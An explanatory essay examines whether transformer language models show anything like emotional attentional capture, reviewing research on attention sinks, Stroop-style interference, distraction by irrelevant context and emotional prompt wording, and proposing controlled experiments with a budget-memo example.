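The premises use "attention" in different senses. Premise 1 is about psychological attention, and even in that sense it is doubtful for quiet emotions such as contentment. Premise 2 is true of softmax attention. If both premises are about softmax attention, premise 1 is false, because no theory of emotion requires fear to change a set of weights that add up to one. If both are about psychological attention, premise 2 needs evidence, which the component's name does not provide.

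Even if "attention" had one fixed meaning, a system could select things without being open to capture. A camera that follows a single face selects part of the scene, but it never gets distracted if nothing else in the scene can redirect it. Even a system that does get distracted may not be having an emotion, as the experiments with red squares show.

Someone who has noticed this ambiguity might argue the other way:

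1. Emotional capture is the capture of psychological attention.
2. Softmax attention is not psychological attention.
3. So transformers cannot have emotional capture.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that nothing else in a transformer could do what psychological attention does. If it did, a similar argument would show that people cannot attend, because the cells of the retina don't.

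The best defence of the missing premise is that softmax attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between token positions. The line about the fire can affect how the network processes a later line about salaries only through softmax attention, so any capture within a forward pass would have to involve it. But capture could occur without a change in the attention weights. A head could give the salary figures the same weight as before while passing on different information, or a later feed-forward network could respond differently to what the head passes on.

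*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how softmax attention carries features from earlier token positions to later ones, where they can bias successive predictions. A feature representing danger could persist this way even if no head gave the word "fire" an unusually large weight. The model's own output is another possible route, since each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Experiments are needed to find out whether either route produces anything like capture, because the differences between the two kinds of attention do not settle the question.

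### What to look for instead

The useful question is therefore whether any process in a transformer, whatever its name, functions as attention does when the alarm interrupts the writer. To answer it, researchers would have to examine the whole model while it performs a task. For conditions 1 to 3, they could start by replacing the storeroom line with a dull but equally unexpected one. They would also have to check whether the summary gets worse.

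Conditions 4 to 6 require evidence that the effect depends on what the item means for the model's own concerns, that it outlasts the item, and that it spreads to other processing. The spread may be especially hard to find. In people, alertness depends partly on brain-stem cells that release norepinephrine across much of the brain, and Lindsay sees no obvious artificial counterpart to general arousal. A transformer would need some other way for one line of text to change the processing of unrelated lines.

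## Whether attention sinks are a form of capture

In many language models, one token receives about half of all the attention weight, or more. It is usually the first token in the text, whatever that token is. Such tokens, called attention sinks, are the most obvious place to look for capture in a transformer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) already use the word in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, where they write that these seemingly meaningless tokens "tend to capture most of the attention". Whether this is capture in the psychologists' sense depends on why the weight goes to these tokens and how that affects the processing of the others.

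### How researchers found attention sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to handle very long conversations. While a model writes, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. The simplest way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. When they tried this with Meta's Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the last 1,024 tokens, the model's predictions became far less accurate.

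They measured the collapse with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the recent tokens, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

The opening words of a book can hardly help predict a word hundreds of pages later. To test whether the content of the first tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed tokens in the first positions, but their content made little difference.

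Later studies measured how much attention weight the first token receives. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained a standard model with 15 billion parameters for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), and the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model, and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the largest, give the first token an average weight above 0.8.

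### Why heads give weight to a token that hardly matters

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights at each position sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The first token is a convenient place for the excess weight because every later position can attend to it, whereas only a few positions can attend to a token near the end.

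The surplus does little harm if the token that receives it has a short value. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that this is so in Llama-3-8B, where the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose that a head gives the first token of the budget memo a weight of 0.8 and the word "salaries" a weight of 0.1, and that their transformed values have lengths of 0.1 and 5. They then contribute vectors of these lengths:

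first token: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

"salaries": 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The first token has eight times the weight of "salaries" but contributes less than a sixth as much. But it also affects how much the other tokens contribute. Without it, the remaining weights would have to grow fivefold to add up to one, and "salaries" would contribute 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A large weight on the sink therefore passes on very little about the first token, but reduces everything else the head adds to the residual stream.

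Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that uses its sink in this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a large weight. Otherwise, the head gives most of its weight to the marker that opens every text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

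Barbero and colleagues also propose a reason why having many heads that do almost nothing helps a model. Each head outputs an average, and if dozens of layers keep averaging, the vectors at different positions become too similar for the network to distinguish. They call this over-mixing. A sink slows it down, so they predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would have stronger sinks.

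The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on pieces of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

In another experiment, they changed a single word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This result is harder to interpret, because removing a token that a model relies on may disturb it in other ways too. In one of their own small models, which had always seen the marker in first position during training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

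### When a sink is mathematically necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a model cannot do certain tasks without a sink. In the paper's task, each sequence starts with an opening marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. The model must output the average of all the vectors so far, leaving out the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

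Suppose the model gives a sizeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The output can stay close to zero only if the value matrix shrinks that token's vector to almost nothing. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, where the average depends on that vector. It can produce both outputs correctly only by giving nearly all its weight to the opening marker wherever the output should be zero. The paper shows that a one-layer model must do this at every position except the trigger for its error to approach zero.

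The proof assumes that the models consist only of softmax attention, without feed-forward networks. It also assumes that fixed labels identify the marker and trigger tokens, that the tokens' contents are random numbers, and that error is measured in the worst case. The result is weaker for models with several layers, since only one layer has to form a sink, and only at some position. The same paper shows that a model with ReLU in place of softmax can solve the task without any sink. These results are good evidence that requiring attention weights to add up to one can force a sink. They do not establish that the heads of a large language model face this kind of task, although the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B seems to.

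### How the first token becomes the sink

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) looked for the parts of OpenAI's GPT-2 that produce its sink. They ran the 124-million-parameter version on 300 short texts of ordinary language, mathematics and computer code. They changed one thing at a time and measured the average attention weight from later tokens to the first. The table lists six of their ten conditions.

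| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's content and keep its position | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position code of the second | 0.017 |
| Remove the constant part of every query | 0.251 |
| Disable three key inputs with very large activations | 0.367 |
| Disable three random key inputs | 0.563 |

The first feed-forward network in GPT-2 turns the vector that encodes position 1 into one with a few extremely large entries, which researchers call massive activations. Every query also contains a learned constant that matches the key these activations produce, so almost any query gives the first position a high score. Many other models have sinks but lack this constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

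Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, describe another way a sink can form, found mainly in Llama-2-7B. Under the causal mask, the first position can draw only on itself, while every later position averages several values. Averaging evens out differences, so the first position's vector varies more than the others. A few neurons in a feed-forward network respond strongly to this greater variation and produce massive activations, and the sink appears in the next layer.

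Li and colleagues tested this by preventing a later token from attending to any earlier position, and that token also became a sink. Increasing the variance of the token's vector had the same effect, but lengthening the vector did not. An experimenter can thus turn an arbitrary word into a sink without changing its meaning.

### Sinks that appear later or move around

Some sinks are more selective. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 11 model families as they processed long solutions to mathematics problems. In six, all from Alibaba's Qwen series, they found tokens that become sinks only in the middle layers. They studied this most closely in DeepSeek-14B, where tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behave normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward network then gives them vectors that point in nearly the same direction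 as the first token's.

These secondary sinks receive less weight than the first token and last for between 2 and 22 layers. They appear at about the depth where the first token's share of attention is smallest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for its decline. The tokens that become secondary sinks carry little meaning, but most other tokens with little meaning do not become sinks. By layer 19, the network's activations already differ between the two groups.

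The text can also affect the layer at which a sink forms. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, compared prompts within the same model. In Qwen3, the sink at the first token formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. In several models, the pattern of variation across the tokens' vectors changed two or three layers before the sink appeared. When Yang and Song altered this pattern directly, later sinks weakened in two models and strengthened in a third. They studied only sinks at the first position, so their results do not show whether a meaningful word elsewhere could become one.

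Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, and every position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in these models that appear, shift and vanish from one step to the next. Most of the sinks in one model, LLaDA-8B, were blanks or white space. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the moving sink also has the smallest norm, or vector length, which suggests that it contributes little despite the attention it receives.

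Diffusion models depend much less on any single sink. When Rulli and colleagues prevented models from giving weight to their strongest sink, LLaDA-8B's score on school mathematics problems went from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas that of Llama-3.1-8B, which writes one token at a time, fell from 0.85 to 0.02. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) made use of this in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, when they removed half of LLaDA's parameters to save computation. Choosing which parameters to remove by a method that discounts sinks raised the average score on eight tests slightly, from 52.7 to 53.2.

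### Models trained without sinks

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, then giving heads another way should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each head, which multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position's vector. Numbers near 0 can suppress the output of a head that has nothing to add. With the gates, the first token's share of the attention weight fell to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters when the attention weights did not have to add up to one.

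Most of the benefit of gating probably comes from the greater flexibility it gives a head, rather than from removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues also tried placing the gate on the values, before the weighted average. This version achieved more than three quarters of the improvement in perplexity, although the first token still received about 30% of the weight. In this version, the largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 125, so a sizeable sink does not require massive activations.

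The gated models, which had no sinks, showed their clearest advantage on very long texts. They scored almost the same as the standard models on texts of 32,000 tokens, the longest used in training. When Qiu and colleagues extended the models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, though they have no rigorous explanation.

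### Is anything being captured?

Condition 1 requires a current task that sets priorities. An experimenter can provide one by asking for a summary of the budget memo, but sinks form even without a task. Gu and colleagues gave several models ordinary text, random tokens, and a single token repeated many times. They counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.3.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
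|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

A string of random tokens has no subject and contains no request, so the model has nothing to be distracted from. Sinks are still nearly as common in random strings as in ordinary text, except in Mistral-7B, where they are somewhat rarer. In the last column, where a single token is repeated, sinks disappear from two of the models because identical tokens end up with identical vectors and the attention weight spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each copy, which probably explains why it still has a sink.

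Sinks seem to meet condition 2, the selection of an item that the task did not call for, since the task did not concern the first token. But a person whose attention goes to a red square has selected the square over other things, while a head that gives 0.8 of its weight to a sink passes on hardly any information about it. The head is more like someone who looks at a blank wall while she listens on the phone, without the wall capturing her attention.

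The evidence on condition 3, measurable harm to task performance, is mixed. People find a green circle faster when the experimenter removes the red square, whereas Llama-3.1-8B almost stops solving mathematics problems when Rulli and colleagues block its sink. That does not prove that sinks are useful in themselves, because a model trained with a sink may come to depend on it, and the gated models do slightly better without one. Any harm would come from the model's design, however. Every text has a first token, so the sink cannot explain why a model would do worse on a memo that mentions a fire than on one that doesn't.

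Sinks clearly fail condition 4, which requires the item to capture attention because it bears on the system's own concerns. In GPT-2, erasing the first token's content hardly changed its average attention weight. If the budget memo began with "Fire" and the software added no opening marker, a heat map would probably show a very large weight on "Fire" in most heads. This would not be evidence of alarm, because "Stationery" would receive about as much weight in the same position.

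Someone who believes that sinks are a form of capture could reply that a red square has no significance either, yet it captures attention. Failing condition 4 would then show only that the capture is not emotional. Like the square, the first token also stands out from its neighbours, because its vector is unlike theirs. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier findings that sinks can make a model use its context less well and lower its accuracy. Secondary sinks make the comparison even more plausible, because they form partway through the network, at only some tokens, and then fade.

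This is a reasonable argument for studying secondary sinks further, but it has two problems. First, models could use context less effectively for many reasons that have nothing to do with distraction. Second, the tokens that become secondary sinks have short value vectors, like the first token, and become sinks just when the first token's share of attention is low. This suggests that they take over its function of letting heads do very little. Wong and colleagues leave open whether secondary sinks affect the text that a model writes.

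An experimenter could test this by preventing a particular token from becoming a secondary sink while leaving the text unchanged. If the salary figures then contributed more to the summary, and the summary became more accurate, that sink would have met condition 3. But it would still have formed at a token with little meaning, and a word such as "fire" is unlikely to become such a sink.

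## Whether salient or emotional text captures a model's processing

The line about the fire could disrupt a model's work on the budget memo even if none of the line's words became an attention sink. Researchers can test for this disruption as psychologists test for capture in people, by adding something irrelevant to a task. Most such experiments add material with no emotional meaning, and they show that even this easily distracts a model.

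### Naming colours instead of reading words

In the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, people name the ink colour of printed colour words. They take longer when the word "red" appears in blue than when it appears in red, because they read words almost automatically. The task requires executive control, which here means following an instruction despite a stronger habit. Language models should face a similar conflict, since their training gives them far more practice with words than with colours.

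*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) presented the first results from giving models this task, and PNAS Nexus published the full study in 2026. According to *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of 1 to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. In some lists every word matched its colour, in others none did, and some lists mixed the two. Other lists contained office words or strings of the letter X.

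The PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o named the colours of mismatched words with 91% accuracy on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. Dolan gives lower figures for the long lists, with GPT-4o at 1% for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10% for 40. Both accounts describe accuracy collapsing on long lists, but neither explains why their figures differ.

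List length alone cannot explain the collapse, because the models named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly. The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, adds that accuracy stayed excellent for matching words but fell to nearly 0% for mismatched words in the mixed lists. With four possible colours, random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero points to a consistent mistake, which was reading the word instead of naming its colour.

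Recognising the Stroop test did not prevent errors. When shown an image of ten mismatched colour words without instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right.

These results are much closer to attentional capture than attention sinks are. The model is told what to prioritize, but it uses information it was told to ignore, and its answers get worse. In the laboratory studies of capture, however, the red square and the green circle were separate objects, whereas a word and its ink are the same object. The models may therefore have selected the right item and then responded to it incorrectly.

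Patel told Dolan that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for a goal to prioritize one representation over another from the start. In his view, softmax attention can impose only a "soft constraint" on reading. Every unmasked token does keep some attention weight, but a head can make that weight negligible. The study also relies on the answers of closed models, whose attention heads outsiders cannot inspect, to infer that the mechanism is missing. The models' failures could have another cause, such as how they encode a crowded image. Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but he would regard this as skill at one task rather than general control.

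### Do newer and larger models still fail?

PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* mentions the complaint that the study's main models are out of date. No Stroop results seem to have appeared for the leading models of autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether the weakness persists in them.

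Some newer systems can write and run a program that reads off the colours, and Patel says they tend to solve the task perfectly when they do. He regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring her vision so that she can't read. His view is reasonable if the question is about control. Using a program also means that a weakness in the underlying network may not show in the finished product.

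Larger models seem less susceptible to interference from salient text. *CogBattery* (2026) compares many models with people on a text-based Stroop task. The models' accuracy fell from 0.926 on matching items to 0.555 on mismatched ones, while people's fell only from 0.976 to 0.925. On mismatched items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. This gap shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 9 in models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only four of the nine such models showed it. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports that scale and training to follow instructions reduce Stroop interference from images but don't eliminate it. Some of the errors it reports may be misunderstandings, because its question, "What color is the word in this image?", can also refer to the colour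 that the word names.

Habits unrelated to colour can also interfere. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, and the usual meaning interferes. Averaged over the models tested, interference was greater when the new meaning was arbitrary than when it was the opposite of the old one. It was also greater when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule in a game than in the style of a technical document.

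A model can have the instruction and every salary figure available and still follow the wrong cue. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models standard psychological tests. Nearly all the models could repeat 50 digits without a mistake, whereas people manage about seven. But the models scored below people on the flanker task, which requires naming the middle letter in a row and ignoring its neighbours, and on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Versions of two models that reason in writing before they answer did better on the flanker task but not on the card sorting.

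### What makes a sentence distracting

Other researchers have studied distraction by adding irrelevant sentences to a problem. Later studies routinely cite *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, which Freda Shi and colleagues published in 2023. For example, a problem might ask how many apples a shopkeeper has left and mention that his brother owns twelve pears, which should not affect the answer.

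Irrelevant text still made models less accurate in 2025. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant items to maths problems and tested six models, all of which got worse as the number of items grew. On problems that take five steps to solve, the accuracy of the steps taken by xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with fifteen. Accuracy fell more on problems with more steps.

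Part of the explanation may be that any word in a prompt becomes a more probable output, even when it comes from an irrelevant sentence or a random string, as *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports. So a word in the budget memo is probably more likely to appear in the summary, whether it is "fire" or "pears". Irrelevant text also slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in most of the models, but it can help. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" until the researchers put a sentence about Russian in front, which made "Spanish" the most probable.

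*Lost in the Noise* (2026) identifies a second factor, the distractor's resemblance to the question. As the resemblance increased, models became less accurate and wrote more while reasoning, apparently because they treated the distractor as useful information. The distractor's length did not have this effect. Folk and Remington found something similar in people, who were distracted by a cue in the colour they were looking for. By this standard, adding last year's salary figures to the memo would disrupt the model most, and adding the storeroom fire would do little harm. A fire alarm, by contrast, interrupts a human writer even though it has nothing to do with budgets.

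### Emotional passages and attention weights

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of emotion on a model's answers and attention weights. They collected passages from out-of-copyright books and sorted them into nine tones, eight emotional and one neutral. They used 1,600 factual questions per tone, with answers of one to three words. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B before and after extra training on such questions. It also shows how often most human readers in a smaller sample gave exactly the expected answer, and the average length of the passages.

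| Tone | Model before training | Model after training | Human readers | Words per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48% | 58% | 47% | 177 |
| Excitement | 39% | 55% | 47% | 59 |
| Sarcastic | 39% | 50% | 40% | 51 |
| Disgust | 38% | 49% | 41% | 44 |
| Happy | 36% | 45% | 42% | 77 |
| Surprise | 36% | 54% | 39% | 48 |
| Sad | 34% | 49% | 45% | 70 |
| Fear | 34% | 47% | 49% | 57 |
| Anger | 31% | 42% | 37% | 49 |

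Before training, the model scored 17 percentage points lower on angry passages than on neutral ones. Training raised both scores but left a gap of 16 points.

The researchers then measured features of each run's attention weights, such as how far back in the text they reached and how evenly they were spread. A simple statistical model using only these measurements could predict whether an answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a correct answer above an incorrect one three times out of four. The best single predictors were based on the weights from the answer's tokens to other tokens. Answers were more often correct when these weights were concentrated on only a few tokens. The weights from other tokens to the answer were somewhat less informative, with an AUC of about 0.68.

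A second statistical model used the same measurements to identify the tone of the passage correctly 86% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which counts every tone equally, was lower, at 0.75. The weights reached furthest across the text in excited passages and were also widely spread in angry ones. In sad, disgusted and surprised passages the weights stayed closer to particular tokens. Fearful passages fell in between, while sarcastic ones had sharp peaks of weight at scattered points.

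This is a poor match for the attentional profiles of human emotions. Mitchell thinks that anger narrows a person's attention to the offender, but the angry passages spread out the model's attention weights. The spread of the weights also had no obvious relation to accuracy, which was low for angry passages and nearly as low for sad ones, where the weights were concentrated.

### Was emotion the cause?

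Angry and neutral passages in this dataset usually come from different books and describe different things, so they differ in content as well as tone. Angry passages may contain more quarrels, pronouns and unfinished sentences, all of which could make questions harder even if the anger itself had no effect.

Length confounds the comparison, because neutral passages were more than twice as long as any others. Attention weights must add up to one and can spread over more tokens in a longer text, so some of the measurements should differ for neutral passages whatever their tone. But length does not explain all the differences, since angry and surprised passages were almost equally long, yet the weights were spread out in one group and concentrated in the other.

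Human readers also scored about 10 points lower on angry passages than on neutral ones, which suggests that some of the questions were harder. But they did as well on fearful passages as on neutral ones, while the model scored 14 points lower. If that comparison is reliable, difficulty for people does not explain the model's lower score on fearful passages. The comparison uses only about 70 questions per tone, so a difference of several points could be due to chance.

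The labels are also uncertain. The researchers kept a passage only if three language models agreed on its tone, but in a test sample the models' majority label matched that of human readers only 58% of the time. All three human readers agreed with each other on only about 63% of passages. Some questions also ask about the emotional content itself, such as the published example "What filled him with fury?" A model that focuses on the fury in that passage is doing what the task requires, so condition 2 is not met.

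The link between attention weights and correct answers is a correlation, since nobody changed the weights to see whether the answers changed. Reichman and colleagues intervened in training instead, by rewriting passages in several tones with the same meaning and penalising the model if its non-emotional representations changed with the tone. This usually improved results on datasets other than the training dataset. But on the emotional passages, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 49.9% after ordinary training and 44.6% after training with the rewritten passages and the penalty. If interference from tone were the main cause of the model's mistakes, we would expect that score to rise. The researchers conclude that tone interacts with other sources of difficulty.

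Even if tone alone affected a model's attention, that would not settle whether the model was in anything like an emotional state. The anger in a text belongs to a character or the author. Someone reading an angry letter from 1850 may find its syntax hard to follow without feeling any anger. The 86% figure shows that a text's tone leaves a trace in the attention weights, but its subject or style might too.

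### Keeping the content fixed

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), two of whom had worked on the passages study, ran a better-controlled experiment in *TEMPER*. They rewrote each of 900 problems, mostly in mathematics, in six emotional tones. In one illustration, a student who needs to work out an exam mark calls the teacher a jerk and the course a "garbage class", but supplies all the necessary numbers. Checks found that the rewriting changed the mathematics in only about 1% of cases.

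Emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points across eighteen models. Translating the problems back into a neutral tone restored most of the lost accuracy, and unemotional paraphrases caused no comparable drop. In the four types of model examined internally, emotional versions also moved the final-layer vectors three to four times further from those of the original problems than neutral versions did.

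This is the best evidence so far that emotional text can impair a model's work on an unemotional task. But the emotional version of the exam problem contains remarks about the teacher that a plain paraphrase would not need, and irrelevant remarks can distract a model even when they are unemotional. A fairer control version would include neutral remarks, such as that the teacher is tall and drives a blue car. Dokme and colleagues also leave open which attention heads are involved. A shift in the final vectors shows that the wording affected the network, which is expected when half the sentence has changed.

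In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a single sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before an otherwise unchanged question. They tested three open models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-V3.2, on six sets of questions ranging from school mathematics to medicine and social situations.

Accuracy mostly changed little, especially in mathematics and medicine. It varied more on questions about social situations, where someone's feelings could plausibly be relevant. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made a modest difference, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by a model. The subtitle of *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns that, for irrelevant context generally, a small average can hide changes in both directions. Still, there was no sign that fear or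 anger consistently disrupted the task.

Both experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Emotional wording did more harm when it ran through the problem than when it was in a separate sentence. The experiments used different models, so this comparison is rough. But if emotional content itself captured a model's processing, a separate sentence about extreme fear should capture it too. The results fit better with the idea that problems are harder for models to process when the relevant numbers are mixed with complaints.

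### When emotional prompts help

Some researchers have tried to improve models' answers by adding emotional remarks to prompts, such as a statement that the user's career depends on the answer. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) tested such remarks on 45 tasks with models that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores rose by 8% on one group of tasks and by 115% on another, BIG-Bench. These are relative gains, so a rise from 10 to 21.5 would count as 115%.

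Later results have been less favourable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that no emotion helped consistently. They got more reliable gains by training a system to choose an emotion for each question, so that a happy sentence might come before one problem and a frightened sentence before the next. These gains are hard to attribute to the model being happy or frightened. A frightened person tends to change in the same ways across many tasks, whereas a model that is sensitive to wording could do better on some questions and worse on others after almost any change to the prompt.

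An improvement would not satisfy condition 3, which requires performance on the task to get worse. It might be evidence of a new priority if the model became more careful with the important question and less careful with everything else. But these studies give the model one question at a time, so they can't show whether it becomes less careful with others.

Decisions about fairness do involve a rival goal. In experiments on altruistic punishment, a bystander gives up some of her own money to take money from someone who kept an unfair share. Zhao, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish more severely. This effect resembles anger more than a change in test scores does, since angry people often accept a loss to retaliate.

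Whether an emotional description makes a model prioritise punishment depends on how the model treats the cost. Suppose the model gives up £1 to punish after either a plain or an emotional description, but gives up £5 only after the emotional one. Punishing would then have gained priority over keeping the money. But an emotional description is evidence that somebody considers the offence serious, and a calm judge could impose a heavier penalty for that reason. The model also has no money to lose, because the amount is only a number in the prompt.

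An experimenter could separate these explanations by making the anger about something irrelevant, such as a parking fine, and leaving the description of the unfair share unchanged. A person who is furious about a parking fine may be harsher with the next offender. If a model did the same, and accepted higher costs to do it, information about the offence could not explain the result. Without such a test, heavier punishment is not enough to tell the explanations apart, because we would expect it from any system whose output depends on the text it has read.

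### The missing experiment

In the emotional Stroop task, people name the ink colours of threatening words such as "murder" and neutral words such as "carpet", and the experimenter compares the delays. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no emotional Stroop or dot-probe test on a language model, but it was too limited to rule out that one exists. The Stroop test would be easy to adapt, since Patel and colleagues already had lists of office words and would only need to add matching lists of threatening ones. The dot-probe task depends on reaction times, so it would need a different measure.

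Several studies come close to testing whether salient or emotional text captures a model's processing. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) asks models to choose ten words from an emotional list, or to complete fragments such as "ange_", which could become "anger" or "angel". This tests whether an induced mood favours words that match it, not whether emotional words interfere with other processing. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses brief stories as distractors, including one about waking up rested on a Saturday and making a sandwich.

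*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compares heat maps from GPT-4o with where people look in scenes that may contain threats. The two overlapped, but the researchers obtained the maps by prompting the model, so the maps are its answers and do not record its internal attention weights. The researchers also acknowledge that they would need neutral and threatening versions of the same scene.

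A direct test could use the budget memo, with instructions to report the salary figures and ignore everything else. Each memo would come in four versions that differ in one line. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Line in the memo | Accuracy of the salary figures |
|---|---|
| No extra line | 96% |
| "Stationery costs were much the same as last year." | 95% |
| "Two cleaners found a piano in the storeroom." | 94% |
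| "Two cleaners burned to death in the storeroom." | 90% |

With these figures, any extra line lowers the score by about one point, and an unexpected line lowers it by another. The remaining four points, the difference between the piano line and the line about the deaths, would be the effect of the emotional content. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would overestimate that effect.

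The two storeroom lines should have the same number of tokens, appear in the same place and be equally similar to the question. They should also be equally surprising to the model, which an experimenter can check from the probabilities it assigns to their tokens. Psychologists cannot match surprise this exactly in people. With 200 memos of each kind, a difference between 94% and 90% would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each kind, it would be more than three times its standard error. An added sentence of condolence should not count as an error, because a calm clerk might also write one.

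To find the heads responsible, the experimenter would measure how much the salary figures contribute to the answer through each head, and pick the heads where this contribution falls more with the deaths than with the piano. She would then run the memo about the deaths again, but give those heads the attention weights they had in the memo about the piano. If accuracy rose from 90% to about 94%, the difference in weights would account for the extra errors on the memo about the deaths. She would need to choose the heads using one set of memos and test them on another, and show that altering the same number of random heads does not have this effect. If replacing the weights had no effect, but replacing the heads' whole outputs raised accuracy, the cause would lie in what the heads passed on and not in how they distributed their weights.

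A positive result would meet conditions 1 to 3. To test condition 4, the experimenter could add an earlier sentence saying that the memo comes from a fire drill in which two cleaners play the victims. If the effect disappeared, that would show it depends on how the model interpreted the line and not just on the word "burned". The experimenter would still have to show that the deaths bear on something the model can be said to care about, perhaps by comparing models that differ in how much their training emphasised human safety.

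A second question about the memo isn't enough to test condition 5, because the line would still be in the text and the model could draw on it again. The experimenter would have to block all later positions from attending to the line. Any remaining impairment would have to come through the vectors of other tokens or through what the model had already written. For condition 6, she could then ask about something unrelated, such as whether a woman who "opened the letter from the hospital and sat down" had received good news or bad. That sentence doesn't mention fires or storerooms, so if the model read it more gloomily after the line about the deaths than after the one about the piano, repeated words would be hard to credit for the difference.

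## Whether steering attention heads or emotion representations amounts to capture

An angry passage differs from a calm one in many ways besides its anger, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a model's mistakes. Steering avoids part of this problem because the experimenter keeps the text the same and changes the model's internal activity or attention weights while it runs. She could increase the weight that certain attention heads give to the line about the storeroom fire, or add a representation of fear to the residual stream while the model processes the budget memo.

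### Steering heads towards marked text

Bold type shows a human reader which part of a page matters most. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, gave language models something similar. With their method, PASTA, a user marks part of a prompt. In a chosen set of heads, the software then multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by 0.01 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again:

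marked token: aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ

unmarked token: 0.01 × aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ

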